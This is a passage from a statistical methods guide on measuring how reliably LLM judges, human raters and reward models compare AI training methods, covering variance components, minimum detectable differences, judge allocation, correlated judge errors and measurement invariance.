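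- σ²_m = (2.501 − 0.326)/5 = 0.435
- σ²_j = (2.022 − 0.326)/5 = 0.339
- σ²_mj = 0.326, including any leftover noise

The single-evaluator ceiling is 0.435/(0.435 + 0.326), or 0.57. That is close to the 0.600 Anand found on the same benchmark with nine other judges and a different rubric.

Most of this interaction comes from differences in how widely the judges spread their scores, rather than in how they rank the models. We can check this by fitting a straight line for each judge that predicts its five scores from the models' averages in the last column. A slope of 1 means the judge separates the models as widely as the panel does on average. The slopes are 1.63 for Claude, 1.61 for Gemini, 1.43 for GPT, 0.34 for Llama and almost exactly zero for Qwen, which gave all five models nearly the same score. These differences in slope account for 93% of the squared leftovers. Four of the five judges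 scored the first three models above the last two. The remaining 7% is still large enough to change the order of the first three.

### The three strongest models

Repeating the calculation with only Gemini, GPT and Claude changes the picture.

| Component | All five models | Top three models |
|---|---|---|
| Models, σ²_m | 0.435 | −0.003 |
| Judges, σ²_j | 0.339 | 0.459 |
| Interaction and noise, σ²_mj | 0.326 | 0.042 |

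The interaction falls to about an eighth of its former size, and the variance between models disappears. Most of the 0.435 came from including two weaker models. Anand found a weaker form of the same effect. Restricting 42 systems to those built on ten current frontier models reduced the systems' share of the variance from 4.5% to 2.8% on MT-Bench and from 19.2% to 15.7% on Arena-Hard. Methods that share an SFT model are probably close together, so a researcher comparing them should not take σ²_m, or a reliability coefficient based on it, from a leaderboard.

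The estimate of σ²_m is negative because MS_m (0.026) is smaller than MS_mj (0.042). The three row averages are slightly closer together than we would expect from the judges' disagreements alone. Negative estimates are common in small tables, even though a variance itself cannot be negative. If the scores are normally distributed and the models are equally good, a table of three models and five judges gives a negative estimate 59% of the time. If σ²_m is as large as σ²_mj, it still does so 15% of the time, so a negative estimate doesn't show that the models are equal. Here the 95% interval for the ratio of σ²_m to σ²_mj runs from zero to about 4.6.

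Negative estimates can also mean that the statistical model is wrong. Its formulas assume that the judges' leanings are independent. If each judge favours a different competitor, the leanings offset one another and the row averages end up unusually close together. That is possible here, because the judges are also the competitors and GPT's score for itself has the largest leftover of the fifteen.

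Researchers usually replace negative variance estimates with zero, as Zhu and colleagues did for two of their components. This makes estimates too high on average, because it removes negative errors but keeps positive ones. Anand's better practice is to report zero when giving shares of the variance but keep the raw value when calculating error.

The table also doesn't show how scores vary between questions. Part of each model's strength is specific to these 80 questions. That part is the same for every judge, so its variance, σ²_mp/80, is included in the estimate of σ²_m. From Zhu and colleagues' figures, differences between questions add 0.005 to 0.008 to the variance of each top model's average. Some of that is shared difficulty, which cancels when models are compared, and the rest would be mistaken for real differences between models. These amounts are trivial compared with 0.435, but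 they matter when σ²_m is near zero. Gemini's lead over GPT is 0.034 points, and its standard error from the choice of questions alone could be as high as 0.11. Separating these sources of variance requires the scores for individual prompts, which few papers release.

### One model's score and the gap between two

Zhu and colleagues report that differences between judges account for more than 94% of the variance in a benchmark score when each question has one answer and one judge scores them all. This figure describes the variance in one model's absolute score, not the uncertainty in a comparison between models. GPT-5.2, for example, scores from 7.91 to 9.71 depending on the judge. They fitted a separate equation to each model, with terms for the question, the answer, the judge and a residual. Because each equation covers only one model, the judge's term combines how harshly the judge scores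 in general with any bias for or against that model.

Subtracting one model's score from another's under the same judge removes the effect of that judge's severity. The variance between judges is 0.435 for Gemini's score and 0.339 for GPT's. If the two sets of scores were unrelated, the gap between the models would have a variance across judges of 0.774, the sum of the two. The five gaps in the table have a variance of only 0.064, one-twelfth of that. The judge is still the largest source of uncertainty about the gap, because the questions, answers and residual noise together add at most 0.029, but the judge's share of the variance is closer to 70% than 94%.

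The cancellation is much weaker when the models are far apart. For Gemini against Qwen, the gap ranges from zero under the Qwen judge to 2.72 under the Gemini judge. Its variance is 1.26, only slightly below the 1.38 expected if the two models' scores were unrelated. The share of variance in a single model's score is therefore a poor guide to a comparison, and researchers should calculate the variance of the gap directly.

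The same caution applies to safety scores. Messing had three judges rate 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall severity made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular responses made up another 16.7%. Severity greatly affects a claim such as "94% of responses are safe", but it does not affect a claim that one method is safer than another, provided the same judges rated both.

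### Separating classes of evaluator

So far, all evaluators have been interchangeable members of one set. A comparison that uses humans, LLM judges and reward models needs to distinguish two kinds of disagreement: members of the same class may disagree with each other, or the classes may disagree as groups. For a table of average scores, the model becomes

X_mcj = μ + ν_m + κ_c + ν_j:c + ν_mc + ν_mj:c

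where c is the evaluator class and j:c means that evaluator j belongs to class c. Class is a fixed facet and evaluators within a class are random. The old interaction has split into σ²_mc, which measures how far the classes differ in the methods they favour, and σ²_mj:c, which measures disagreement within classes.

With two methods, the calculation needs only the difference between the scores each evaluator gives them. The invented table in the first section showed gains for method B of +0.4 from humans, +0.9 from an LLM judge and −0.2 from a reward model. Suppose each gain is an average over three evaluators of that type.

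| Class | Gains for B from three evaluators | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | +0.3, +0.4, +0.5 | +0.4 | 0.01 |
| LLM judges | +0.7, +0.9, +1.1 | +0.9 | 0.04 |
| Reward models | −0.5, −0.2, +0.1 | −0.2 | 0.09 |

The average variance within a class is 0.047. The three class averages have a variance of 0.303, and multiplying by the three evaluators in each class gives a mean square of 0.910. After removing the part due to individual evaluators, the variance between classes is (0.910 − 0.047)/3, or 0.288. Both 0.047 and 0.288 describe a gap between two scores, so each is twice the corresponding component. Halving them gives 0.023 for σ²_mj:c and 0.144 for σ²_mc.

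In this example, most of the disagreement is between classes of judge. Adding more LLM judges would make the estimate of their preferences more precise, but would not bring it closer to the human estimate. Each class's gain has a standard error of √(0.047/3), or 0.12, and a 95% interval of about ±0.31. This interval excludes zero for B's gains with humans and LLM judges, but includes zero for its loss with reward models.

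Pooling the variances assumes that evaluators disagree equally in every class. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) had two human and seven AI raters score 120 essays by 30 students of Chinese, and the component combining the three-way interaction and random noise was about 4.5 times as large for the AI raters as for the human raters. Anand found the opposite with a set of summarisation systems. Relative to the real variance between systems, rater-by-system variance was 0.07 to 0.13 for LLM judges, 0.34 for human experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. Estimating the components separately for each class is safer when there are enough evaluators.

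Song and colleagues' results also show that averaging across classes without choosing the weights can make scores less reliable. For one type of essay, a human and one AI rater gave more reliable scores than the same human and two AI raters. Adding the second AI rater raised the AI's weight in the average from a half to two-thirds. Averaging within each class first avoids this problem.

### Putting three kinds of score on a common footing

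The nested analysis requires comparable gaps, but rubric scores, wins and rewards have different units. One solution is to convert each evaluator's judgment on each prompt into a preference, coded as 1 if B's response scored higher, 0 if A's did and 0.5 for a tie. This works for all three classes, and it avoids the arbitrary zero of reward scores because it compares only responses to the same prompt.

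Preferences don't show how much better one response is than another, so a method that is slightly better on 60% of prompts and far worse on the rest still wins the comparison. Coarse rubrics also produce many ties. Random errors pull an evaluator's win rate towards 50%, so a noisy class of evaluators can appear to disagree with a careful one even when neither is biased towards a method.

The alternative is to standardise the scores by subtracting each evaluator's average score for the prompt and dividing by the standard deviation of its scores. This keeps the relative size of the differences between an evaluator's scores, but removes differences in how severely evaluators score and how much of the scale they use. Anand found that five open-weight judges disagreed 2.92 times as much across model families as within them, but only 2.17 times as much after standardising, so some of the original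 contrast came from differences in scale use.

Standardising has drawbacks too. The result no longer has units that a reader can relate to the rubric. It also depends on which responses are in the set, since adding a very poor method widens the spread and shrinks the standardised gap between the other two. The most serious problem arises when an evaluator's scores barely differ between methods. In the MT-Bench table, the Qwen judge's average scores for the five models have a standard deviation of 0.07, against 1.16 for the Claude judge. Dividing by these figures would magnify Qwen's differences 17 times as much as Claude's and make what may be noise look like a strong preference. Dividing by the spread of individual responses' scores instead would reduce this problem but not remove it.

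A reasonable approach is to use preferences to compare classes of evaluators and the original scores to study evaluators within a class. If standardised scores and preferences lead to different conclusions about which class favours which method, the paper should report both.

### When to use a mixed model

The mean-square formulas need numerical scores and a complete table. A mixed model is a regression that can do without both. It contains fixed effects, each estimated as a number of its own, and random effects, which it describes by their variance. For two methods with repeated verdicts, the formula in lme4, a widely used package for the statistical language R, is:

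`score ~ method + (1|prompt) + (1|judge) + (1|method:prompt) + (1|method:judge) + (1|prompt:judge) + (1|method:prompt:judge)`

Each term in brackets adds one variance component to the model, and the residual variance is σ²_e. Method is a fixed effect because the researcher chose these two methods deliberately, and because two methods provide almost no information about σ²_m. The coefficient for method is the gap, and its standard error accounts for the judges' leanings. Without `(1|method:judge)`, the model would treat every judge as having the same view of the two methods, which usually makes the standard error too small. Replacing `method` with `method*class` and giving every evaluator a unique label adds evaluator classes to the model.

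*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a general case for statistical models of this kind. It distinguishes a system's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. Papers often report one figure without specifying which accuracy it measures, although the two have different margins of error. NIST's researchers tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks and found that some pairs differed significantly on the benchmark questions but not on all similar questions. An evaluator who writes down a statistical model has to choose which accuracy to estimate, just as they have to choose whether to treat judges as fixed or random.

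NIST's analysis used generalized linear mixed models, which extend mixed models to outcomes such as right or wrong. Their estimates of accuracy on the wider set of questions were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. The method also revealed differences that an average hides. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the tested models averaged about 83% on both a set of table puzzles and a set of logic problems, but their results on the table puzzles varied less when they repeated a question and more from one question to another. The benchmarks had answer keys, so the study doesn't show how well the approach handles disagreement between judges.

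The main objection to such models is that they require more assumptions, as NIST acknowledges. In a complete design with two methods, the mixed model's estimate of the gap is the average of the evaluators' gaps, which anyone can calculate by hand. The mixed model is worth using in three situations.

The first is missing cells. ANOVA software may reject incomplete data, as AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.generalizability* (2026) does. A mixed model can use the remaining cells, provided the gaps are planned or random.

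When each score is a binary win or loss, its random variance is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of winning. This variance is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0 or 100%. A logistic mixed model allows for this by working with log-odds, log[P/(1 − P)]. Using this model doesn't always change the conclusions. When Messing refitted an analysis of multiple-choice answers this way, the largest component barely changed, from 72.2% to 71.4% of the variance, but the share for prompt wording rose from 2.7% to 6.1%. Components on the log-odds scale and components of raw scores have different units, so they can't be combined in one calculation.

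Rubric scores are ordinal, so the step from 4 to 5 may be harder to achieve than the step from 2 to 3. The Stanford AIMS Lab considers it usually defensible to ignore this when there are five or more roughly evenly spaced categories. Problems arise near the ends of the scale. In the MT-Bench table, the Gemini judge gave the three best models between 9.62 and 9.88 out of 10, which left little room to separate them. An ordinal model estimates a hidden quality and a set of thresholds that divide it into categories. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one such model separately to human and LLM ratings of summaries. The log-odds of a score of c + 1 instead of c equal the summary's quality minus the sum of the rater's severity, the criterion's strictness and the threshold for that step. The model separates out severity well but has no term for a rater who favours one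 system, so a comparison of methods would have to add one.

A ready-made package may not treat the method as the object of measurement, so its setup is worth checking before use. *The Generalizability-Theory Core*, the guide to the R package aiEvalR, treats the task as the object and the model as a source of error. Someone comparing methods would need to enter the method where the package expects the task. Otherwise the package would count differences between methods as noise.

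### Fitting the model with few evaluators

The usual way to fit a linear mixed model is restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which finds the variances that make the data most probable after allowing for the fixed effects. With complete, balanced data, REML gives the same estimates as ANOVA unless an ANOVA estimate is negative, in which case REML gives zero. Kishore found that the two agreed to three decimal places.

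No fitting method can make up for a shortage of evaluators. Kishore estimated the difference in severity between three LLM raters at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136, despite having 7,200 ratings. The table below shows the equivalent uncertainty when comparing two methods, assuming that evaluators' gains are normally distributed and that there are enough prompts to ignore other noise. The second column shows how far the true standard deviation of the gains could be from the estimate. The third shows how many standard errors a 95% interval for the average gain must extend on each side.

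| Evaluators | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | Standard errors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 4.30 |
| 4 | 0.57 to 3.7 | 3.18 |
| 6 | 0.62 to 2.5 | 2.57 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 2.26 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 2.09 |

The usual multiplier of 1.96 is far too small for three or four evaluators. Even the five-by-five table gives only a rough estimate of its single-evaluator ceiling. The estimate is 0.57, with a 95% interval from about 0.17 to 0.93 under the same assumption of normality.

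Ecologists face the same problem when they have only a few field sites. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, discusses a common rule that a random effect needs at least five levels. His simulations showed that having fewer makes its variance hard to estimate but has little influence on the fixed effects. Having few evaluators is therefore less of a concern for differences in severity, which cancel out of the gap anyway, than for the method-by-evaluator interaction, whose variance directly affects the standard error of the gap.

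Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data and recalculating the result, have a similar limit. Most researchers resample only the prompts, which ignores disagreement between judges. Anand found that the resulting margins were too small by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8. Resampling the judges as well is right in principle, but with only three judges, one sample in nine contains the same judge three times and so shows no disagreement. A parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from the fitted model, avoids this problem but relies on the uncertain variance estimates.

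A Bayesian fit combines the data with a prior, which states which variances are plausible before seeing the data, and returns a range of values. It cannot give a negative variance, and it includes the uncertainty about σ²_mj in the uncertainty about the gap. With three or four evaluators, though, the prior will strongly influence the answer. A defensible prior comes from earlier studies of similarly close methods, and the researcher should repeat the analysis with a wider one. If the conclusion changes, it is better to treat the evaluators as fixed, publish the gap for each and limit the claim to those evaluators.

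## How many evaluators and prompts a comparison needs

A generalizability study, or G-study, estimates variance components. A decision study, or D-study, uses those components to predict how precise a comparison would be with different numbers of prompts, evaluators and repeats. A D-study needs only calculation, so a team can run it before paying for more judgments.

### From variance components to a margin of error

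Suppose each method answers n_p prompts, and each of n_j evaluators scores every answer n_r times. Averaging shrinks a variance component in proportion to the number of independent draws behind it. An evaluator brings the same liking for one method's style to every prompt, so σ²_mj shrinks with the number of evaluators only. Severity and prompt difficulty cancel out of the comparison, which leaves four terms in the relative error variance of a method's score:

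σ²_δ = σ²_mp/n_p + σ²_mj/n_j + σ²_mpj/(n_p·n_j) + σ²_e/(n_p·n_j·n_r)

The generalizability coefficient follows directly:

Eρ² = σ²_m/(σ²_m + σ²_δ)

The gap between two methods contains an error from each, so its variance is 2σ²_δ. The minimum detectable difference (MDD) is the smallest observed gap that would be significant at the 95% level:

MDD = 1.96·√(2σ²_δ)

The MDD is more useful than Eρ² for comparing two methods, because Eρ² depends on σ²_m, which is hard to estimate from only two methods. Anand found that even with 42 systems, the uncertainty in σ²_m was larger than the estimate itself, while the MDD was accurate to about 7%.

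The MDD is still an optimistic planning target. If the true gap equals the MDD, the observed gap will reach significance only about half the time. For it to reach significance four times in five, the true gap must be about 1.43 times the MDD. The factor of 1.96 also assumes that the variance components come from a large study. A team that relies on the spread among its own three judges needs 4.30 instead, as the previous section showed. If the claim is about the methods rather than two particular trained models, σ²_δ gains another term, the variance between training runs divided by the number of runs per method, which adding prompts or evaluators does not reduce.

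### The single-evaluator ceiling

As the number of prompts grows with a single evaluator, every error term approaches zero except σ²_mj. Eρ² then approaches σ²_m/(σ²_m + σ²_mj), the single-evaluator ceiling, and the MDD approaches 1.96·√(2σ²_mj). This standard D-study result applies to human raters and reward models as well as LLM judges.

In the five-by-five MT-Bench table, the variance between models (σ²_m) is 0.435 and the model-by-judge variance (σ²_mj) is 0.326, which limits one judge's reliability to 0.57. Three judges raise that limit to 0.435/(0.435 + 0.326/3), or 0.80, a conventional threshold for adequate reliability. However, two much weaker models account for most of σ²_m, so these coefficients don't show whether the panel can separate the leading models.

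Gemini 3 Flash, in first place, led Claude Sonnet 4.6, in third, by 0.138 points. Setting the MDD equal to this gap, and ignoring noise from the prompts, gives

n_j = 2 × 1.96² × σ²_mj/0.138²

The comparison needs 17 judges if σ²_mj is 0.042, the value for the top three models. It would need about 130 at the five-model value of 0.326, but that value is a poor guide to this pair because it mostly reflects how judges treat the two weaker models.

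Even the estimate of 17 judges is rough. Assuming normal scores, the 95% interval for σ²_mj among the top three models corresponds to 8 to 62 judges. The judges also happen to agree more about this pair than about the other two pairs. Their five gaps have a variance of 0.023, while the formula assumes 0.084. With 0.023 and the larger multiplier that a small panel requires, eight judges would be enough. A team interested in one pair of methods should calculate the variance of that pair's gap in a pilot, and treat any answer based on five judges as a first guess.

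### Four sets of prompts and two universes of judges

Anand made the largest measurement of these quantities. Nine judges scored the responses of 42 systems three times each on the 0–5 rubric, for about 350,000 judgments. The table compares all nine judges with the six current ones, which Anand treats as the main universe. Anand selected the screened set to tell systems apart. It had 59 systems, including some duplicates for the null comparison.

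| Prompts | Ceiling, nine judges (95% interval) | Ceiling, six current judges (95% interval) | MDD, one of nine judges, 30 prompts | Judges needed for Eρ² = 0.8, from nine / from six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 (0.46–0.72) | 0.798 (0.68–0.87) | 0.63 | 25 / 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 (0.55–0.80) | 0.829 (0.71–0.90) | 0.58 | 7 / 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 (0.69–0.86) | 0.918 (0.86–0.95) | 0.71 | 2 / 1 |
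| Screened set | 0.746 (0.65–0.81) | 0.929 (0.89–0.95) | 1.24 | 2 / 1 |

The last column assumes 30 prompts and three repeats. If only current judges are admitted, every ceiling rises and three of the four exceed 0.8. A benchmark's reliability figure therefore means little unless the paper says which population of judges the figure applies to. The Arena-Hard figures are the least certain because they rest on 17 prompts.

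A benchmark with a smaller MDD isn't necessarily better, because systems may also score closer together on it. System averages spanned 2.63 points on the screened set and 1.09 on MT-Bench. Relative to the spread between systems, the MDD was smallest on Arena-Hard, at 1.57 standard deviations, and largest on MT-Bench, at 2.67.

Anand's variance components for MT-Bench show how prompts and judges trade off. The published values are 0.044 for σ²_m, 0.286 for σ²_mp and 0.267 for σ²_mpj. The nine-judge ceiling implies a σ²_mj of about 0.029, and the MDD implies a σ²_e of about 0.117. With these values and one verdict per judge on each response, the formula gives the following MDDs.

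| Prompts | 1 judge | 2 judges | 6 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 80 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 500 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Unlimited | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Two judges on 30 prompts do as well as one judge on 500, with an eighth of the judgments.

MT-Bench seems to need 25 judges partly because the estimate uses only 30 prompts. With 30 prompts, Eρ² cannot exceed 0.82 however many judges there are, so reaching 0.80 takes a very large panel. With all 80 MT-Bench questions, the same variance components imply that about five judges would be enough. Anand's advice to add judges before prompts is sound for someone who has hundreds of prompts and one judge, but not for someone with six judges and 30 prompts.

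When every judge scores every response, the best ratio of prompts to judges is σ²_mp/σ²_mj. For a fixed number of judgments, the terms divided by n_p·n_j don't change, so only σ²_mp/n_p and σ²_mj/n_j matter, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. For MT-Bench the ratio is about 10, and Anand's calculated optima agree: 30 prompts and 4 judges for 120 judgments per system, 60 and 6 for 360, and 108 and 10 for 1,080. One verdict from each judge per response was best at every budget. Messing found similarly little benefit from repeats in a D-study of absolute safety scores. Using three judges and three wordings of the judging instructions cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with five wordings and eight repeats cost 120 times as much and reduced the error only 3% further.

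### Why resampling the prompts is not enough

Resampling only the prompts in a single-judge comparison makes the confidence interval too narrow, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8 in Anand's data. The margins of error were 0.34 to 0.49 points, when they should have been 0.58 to 1.24.

Adding prompts makes the problem worse. With the MT-Bench components above, the prompt-only margin at 30 prompts is 0.41 when the correct margin is 0.63, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true gap about 80% of the time. At 500 prompts, the prompt-only margin shrinks to 0.10 but the correct margin is still 0.49, and coverage drops to about 32%. The interval narrows around this judge's opinion of the gap, which is the wrong quantity if the paper's claim covers other judges. Messing found the same pattern in simulations. In one application, rating the ideology of texts, intervals that ignored judges and prompt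 wording covered the target 49% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that included them.

### Measured MDDs and published gains

Anand's collection of published gains draws on 157 headline improvements. It includes 60 gains on rubric scales and 53 in win rates, and leaves out 44 on scales with no clear conversion to 0–5. Conversion matters because a gain of 0.2 on MT-Bench's 1–10 scale is only 0.11 on a 0–5 scale.

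Seventeen of the 60 rubric gains were on MT-Bench. Their median was 0.17 points, and all were below the benchmark's MDD of 0.54 points at 80 questions. Nine of the papers reporting these gains stated how many questions they used, and their gains were still below the MDD when it was recalculated for each paper.

The threshold of 0.54 is probably too high for many of these papers, because it comes from the nine-judge universe and from systems that differ widely. The ceiling for the six current judges would imply an MDD of about 0.39 if the other components stayed the same. In the five-by-five table, dropping the two weakest models cut σ²_mj to an eighth, which would cut the long-run MDD to about a third, and two methods trained from one SFT model may be even more alike. A paper that claims only that one particular judge prefers its method can leave out σ²_mj, which gives an MDD of about 0.25.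 MT-Bench's native scoring protocol makes less difference, lowering the MDD at 30 prompts from 0.61 to 0.56 on matched data. The median gain of 0.17 is below most of these thresholds, so the typical claim is still weak, but the conclusion about all seventeen depends on the strictest threshold.

Anand found that 60% to 73% of the full set of 60 rubric gains were smaller than the MDDs of the public benchmarks at their usual sizes, depending on the benchmark. These figures are upper bounds, because correcting for either of two problems would lower them. Most of the gains came from one-off evaluations whose MDDs nobody has measured, and some of those evaluations may have used more prompts than the benchmarks Anand applied to them. Anand's generic rubric also separates systems less well than a benchmark's own protocol can.

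The results for win rates were no better. With one judge and both orders of presentation, the MDD was 10.1 percentage points at Arena-Hard's 500 prompts and 9.8 at AlpacaEval 2's 805. Of the 53 published gains, 70% were smaller than the MDD with one judge, and 51% were smaller than the MDD with two. These MDDs come from Anand's own prompts and baseline, so the same caution applies. As a rough check on the example design for DPO and PPO, which had six judges and 200 prompts, the variance components implied by Anand's pairwise figures give an MDD of about 7 points, before adding the variance between training runs.

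### Dividing the judging among a panel

A team with five judges doesn't have to send every response to all of them. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu et al.) compares four ways to allocate the same number of judge calls. Let n be the number of prompts, B the judge calls per prompt and K the size of the panel. For a single model, σ²_g is the variance between its responses to the same prompt, σ²_j is the variance between judges and σ²_ε is the remaining variance. The table leaves out the variance between prompts, which is the same for all four allocations. The third column applies the formulas to GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench, with 80 questions and five calls per question. The last column shows how often each allocation ranked a different model first, out of five, than the full data did.

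| Allocation | Variance of one model's score | GPT-5.2 | Top model differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge scores everything | σ²_j + (σ²_g + σ²_ε)/(nB) | 0.34060 | 0.513 |
| A random judge for each response | (σ²_g + σ²_j + σ²_ε)/(nB) | 0.00245 | 0.328 |
| Every judge on every response | (Kσ²_g + σ²_ε)/(nB) | 0.00236 | 0.272 |
| Judges take turns (rotation) | (σ²_g + σ²_ε)/(nB) | 0.00160 | 0.200 |

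With a single judge, σ²_j stays the same however many calls are made. Increasing the budget from 5 to 50 calls per question left the single judge's error rate at about 50%, while the error rate fell to 0.2% with rotation, which gives each judge an equal share of the calls and uses each call on a new response. Sending every response to all five judges cancels their differences in severity, but five calls then cover only one response per question, so chance variation between responses matters more. On MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations where the models were further apart, a single judge picked a different top model in 20% of trials, and the other three allocations never did.

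These error rates measure how well each allocation recovers the panel's own average ranking. They also depend on Gemini and GPT being only 0.034 points apart. In a comparison of two methods, rotation should have less of an advantage over random allocation if the same judge scores both methods' responses to each prompt, because the judge's severity then cancels out under either allocation.

Rotating the judges is the most efficient way to use a panel. With Anand's MT-Bench components and 80 prompts, one judge gives an MDD of 0.54. Six judges taking turns, each scoring both methods on its share of the prompts, would reduce it to about 0.32 with the same number of judgments. Having all six score every prompt would reduce it to 0.27 but require six times as many judgments. A sensible compromise is to rotate the judges over most of the prompts and have all of them score a subset, to provide data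 for estimating the components.

Rotation cancels only each judge's average departure from the panel. If a judge is lenient on reasoning and strict on creative writing, that difference remains as noise, which more calls reduce. Zhu and colleagues recommend shuffling the prompts first, because one judge might otherwise get most of the maths in a benchmark sorted by topic. Rotation also treats the panel as fixed, so the σ²_mj/n_j term remains for a claim about current judges in general. No allocation removes a bias that the whole panel shares.

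### Panels with fewer independent opinions than members

Shared errors limit what a panel can add. If k judges make errors with an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the average of their verdicts is only as precise as the average of

k_eff = k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent judges. As k grows, this approaches 1/ρ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven developers as judges of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and a judge made an error when it disagreed with their most common label. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more such judges would raise this to at most about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced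 fewer than one such item. Changing the prompt or temperature made almost no difference, and a test on pairwise preferences gave 1.99 effective votes.

Asking one judge repeatedly adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that when the same Qwen3 model voted repeatedly on a set of adversarial comparisons, the correlations between its votes' errors were 0.94 to 0.97. For the smallest model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) found that the error in rubric scores fell sharply from one judge to three and then levelled off.

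The effective number depends on the panel's task. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the analysis with 32 judges and again found about two votes when they counted right and wrong answers. When they measured how well the panel reproduced the full distribution of human labels, the same judges were worth 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels per item. A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. The 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, amounted to about 2.6 votes and still beat every individual judge. In Kohli's study, however, the best single judge matched or beat the panel, although identifying that judge requires human labels.

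These results are compatible with the D-study formula, which divides σ²_mj by the full number of judges, because they concern a different error. Anand tested that division by combining judges into groups of two or three, and the observed variance was between 0.93 and 1.11 times the prediction. Suppose each judge's lean towards a method has variance v, and any two judges' leans have correlation ρ. The part of the lean that judges don't share has variance v(1 − ρ), which appears as σ²_mj, and averaging reduces it as the formula predicts. The shared part, with variance vρ, raises or lowers a method's score with every judge, so a G-study of LLM judges counts it in σ²_m, as if it were a real difference between methods.

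Adding judges can therefore raise Eρ² without bringing the scores much closer to human opinion. In Anand's test on summaries that experts had also rated, going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised Eρ² from 0.711 to 0.959, but raised the rank correlation with the experts only from 0.596 to 0.710. The last several increases in the size of the design did not improve the correlation.

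Kohli's figure of two votes can't replace n_j in the formula because it comes from errors on individual items, and shared errors distort a comparison only if they favour one method. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had judges from three developers assess pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena. All three disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of the pairs, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. Each pair had only one human vote, so some of these disagreements reflect unusual voters rather than mistaken judges. Human votes showed a clear winner for 23 pairs of systems, and the three judges all reached the same wrong conclusion on only one of them. Estimating the effective number of judges for a comparison of methods would require measuring the gaps between many pairs of methods with both human and LLM judges, then correlating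 the LLM judges' errors in those gaps.

Studies disagree about how much it helps to mix judges from different developers. Anand's open-weight judges disagreed about twice as much across model families as within them, so a panel from one family would tend to underestimate σ²_mj. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Kohli found a much smaller difference, about 0.44 against 0.39, and the three most similar pairs of judges all came from different developers. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of judges to 1.93.

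Measuring how much judges' errors overlap is more reliable than inferring it from who developed the judges. Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two with judges whose errors overlapped less with the rest of the panel. This increased their measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and the replacements ranked between fifteenth and thirty-second.

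## Testing whether evaluators measure the same quality

Judges can agree closely with one another and still reward the wrong thing. In Anand's test on SummEval, a collection of expert-rated summaries from 16 systems, a larger design made the scores much more repeatable but not much closer to the experts' ranking. The judges were especially bad at identifying the best systems. At every design size, their top three contained only 23% to 32% of the experts' top three, compared with 18.8% expected from picking three at random. The test covers only one dimension of one old task, and the best systems may have been too close for anyone to rank.

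A generalizability coefficient can't reveal a bias that every judge shares, because it counts that bias as a real difference between methods. Tests of measurement invariance instead check whether responses of equal quality get the same scores, regardless of which method produced them or which evaluator scored them.

### Levels of invariance

Meredith's definition, as Sühr and colleagues restate it, uses X for the observed scores and ξ for the true quality, which nobody can observe directly. The scores are invariant if

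F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every level of quality y and every group g. F is the distribution of the scores, and the vertical bar means "given".

Researchers test this condition with a factor model, which infers the hidden quality from several scores that depend on it. Suppose a rubric has separate scores for accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity. In group g, the score on dimension i is

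X_ig = α_ig + λ_ig·ξ + ε_ig

The intercept α is the expected score of a response whose quality is zero on the hidden scale. The loading λ is the number of points the score rises for each unit of quality, and ε is noise. The groups can match at several levels, each stricter than the last:

- **Configural invariance:** the same dimensions depend on the same hidden quality in every group, but the loadings and intercepts may differ.
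- **Metric invariance:** the loadings are also equal, so a unit of quality is worth the same number of points in every group.
- **Scalar invariance:** the intercepts are also equal, so responses of equal quality get equal scores on average.

A still stricter level requires equal amounts of noise. Comparing averages doesn't need it.

### Evaluators or methods as the groups

The level a comparison needs depends on what the groups are. Let q_A and q_B be the average quality of responses from methods A and B.

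If the groups are evaluators, such as humans and LLM judges who score the same responses, each group's gap on dimension i is λ_i(q_B − q_A). The intercept cancels, as severity did in the earlier sections, so metric invariance is enough to compare the size of the gap across evaluators. The judges' unequal slopes in the MT-Bench table violate metric invariance.

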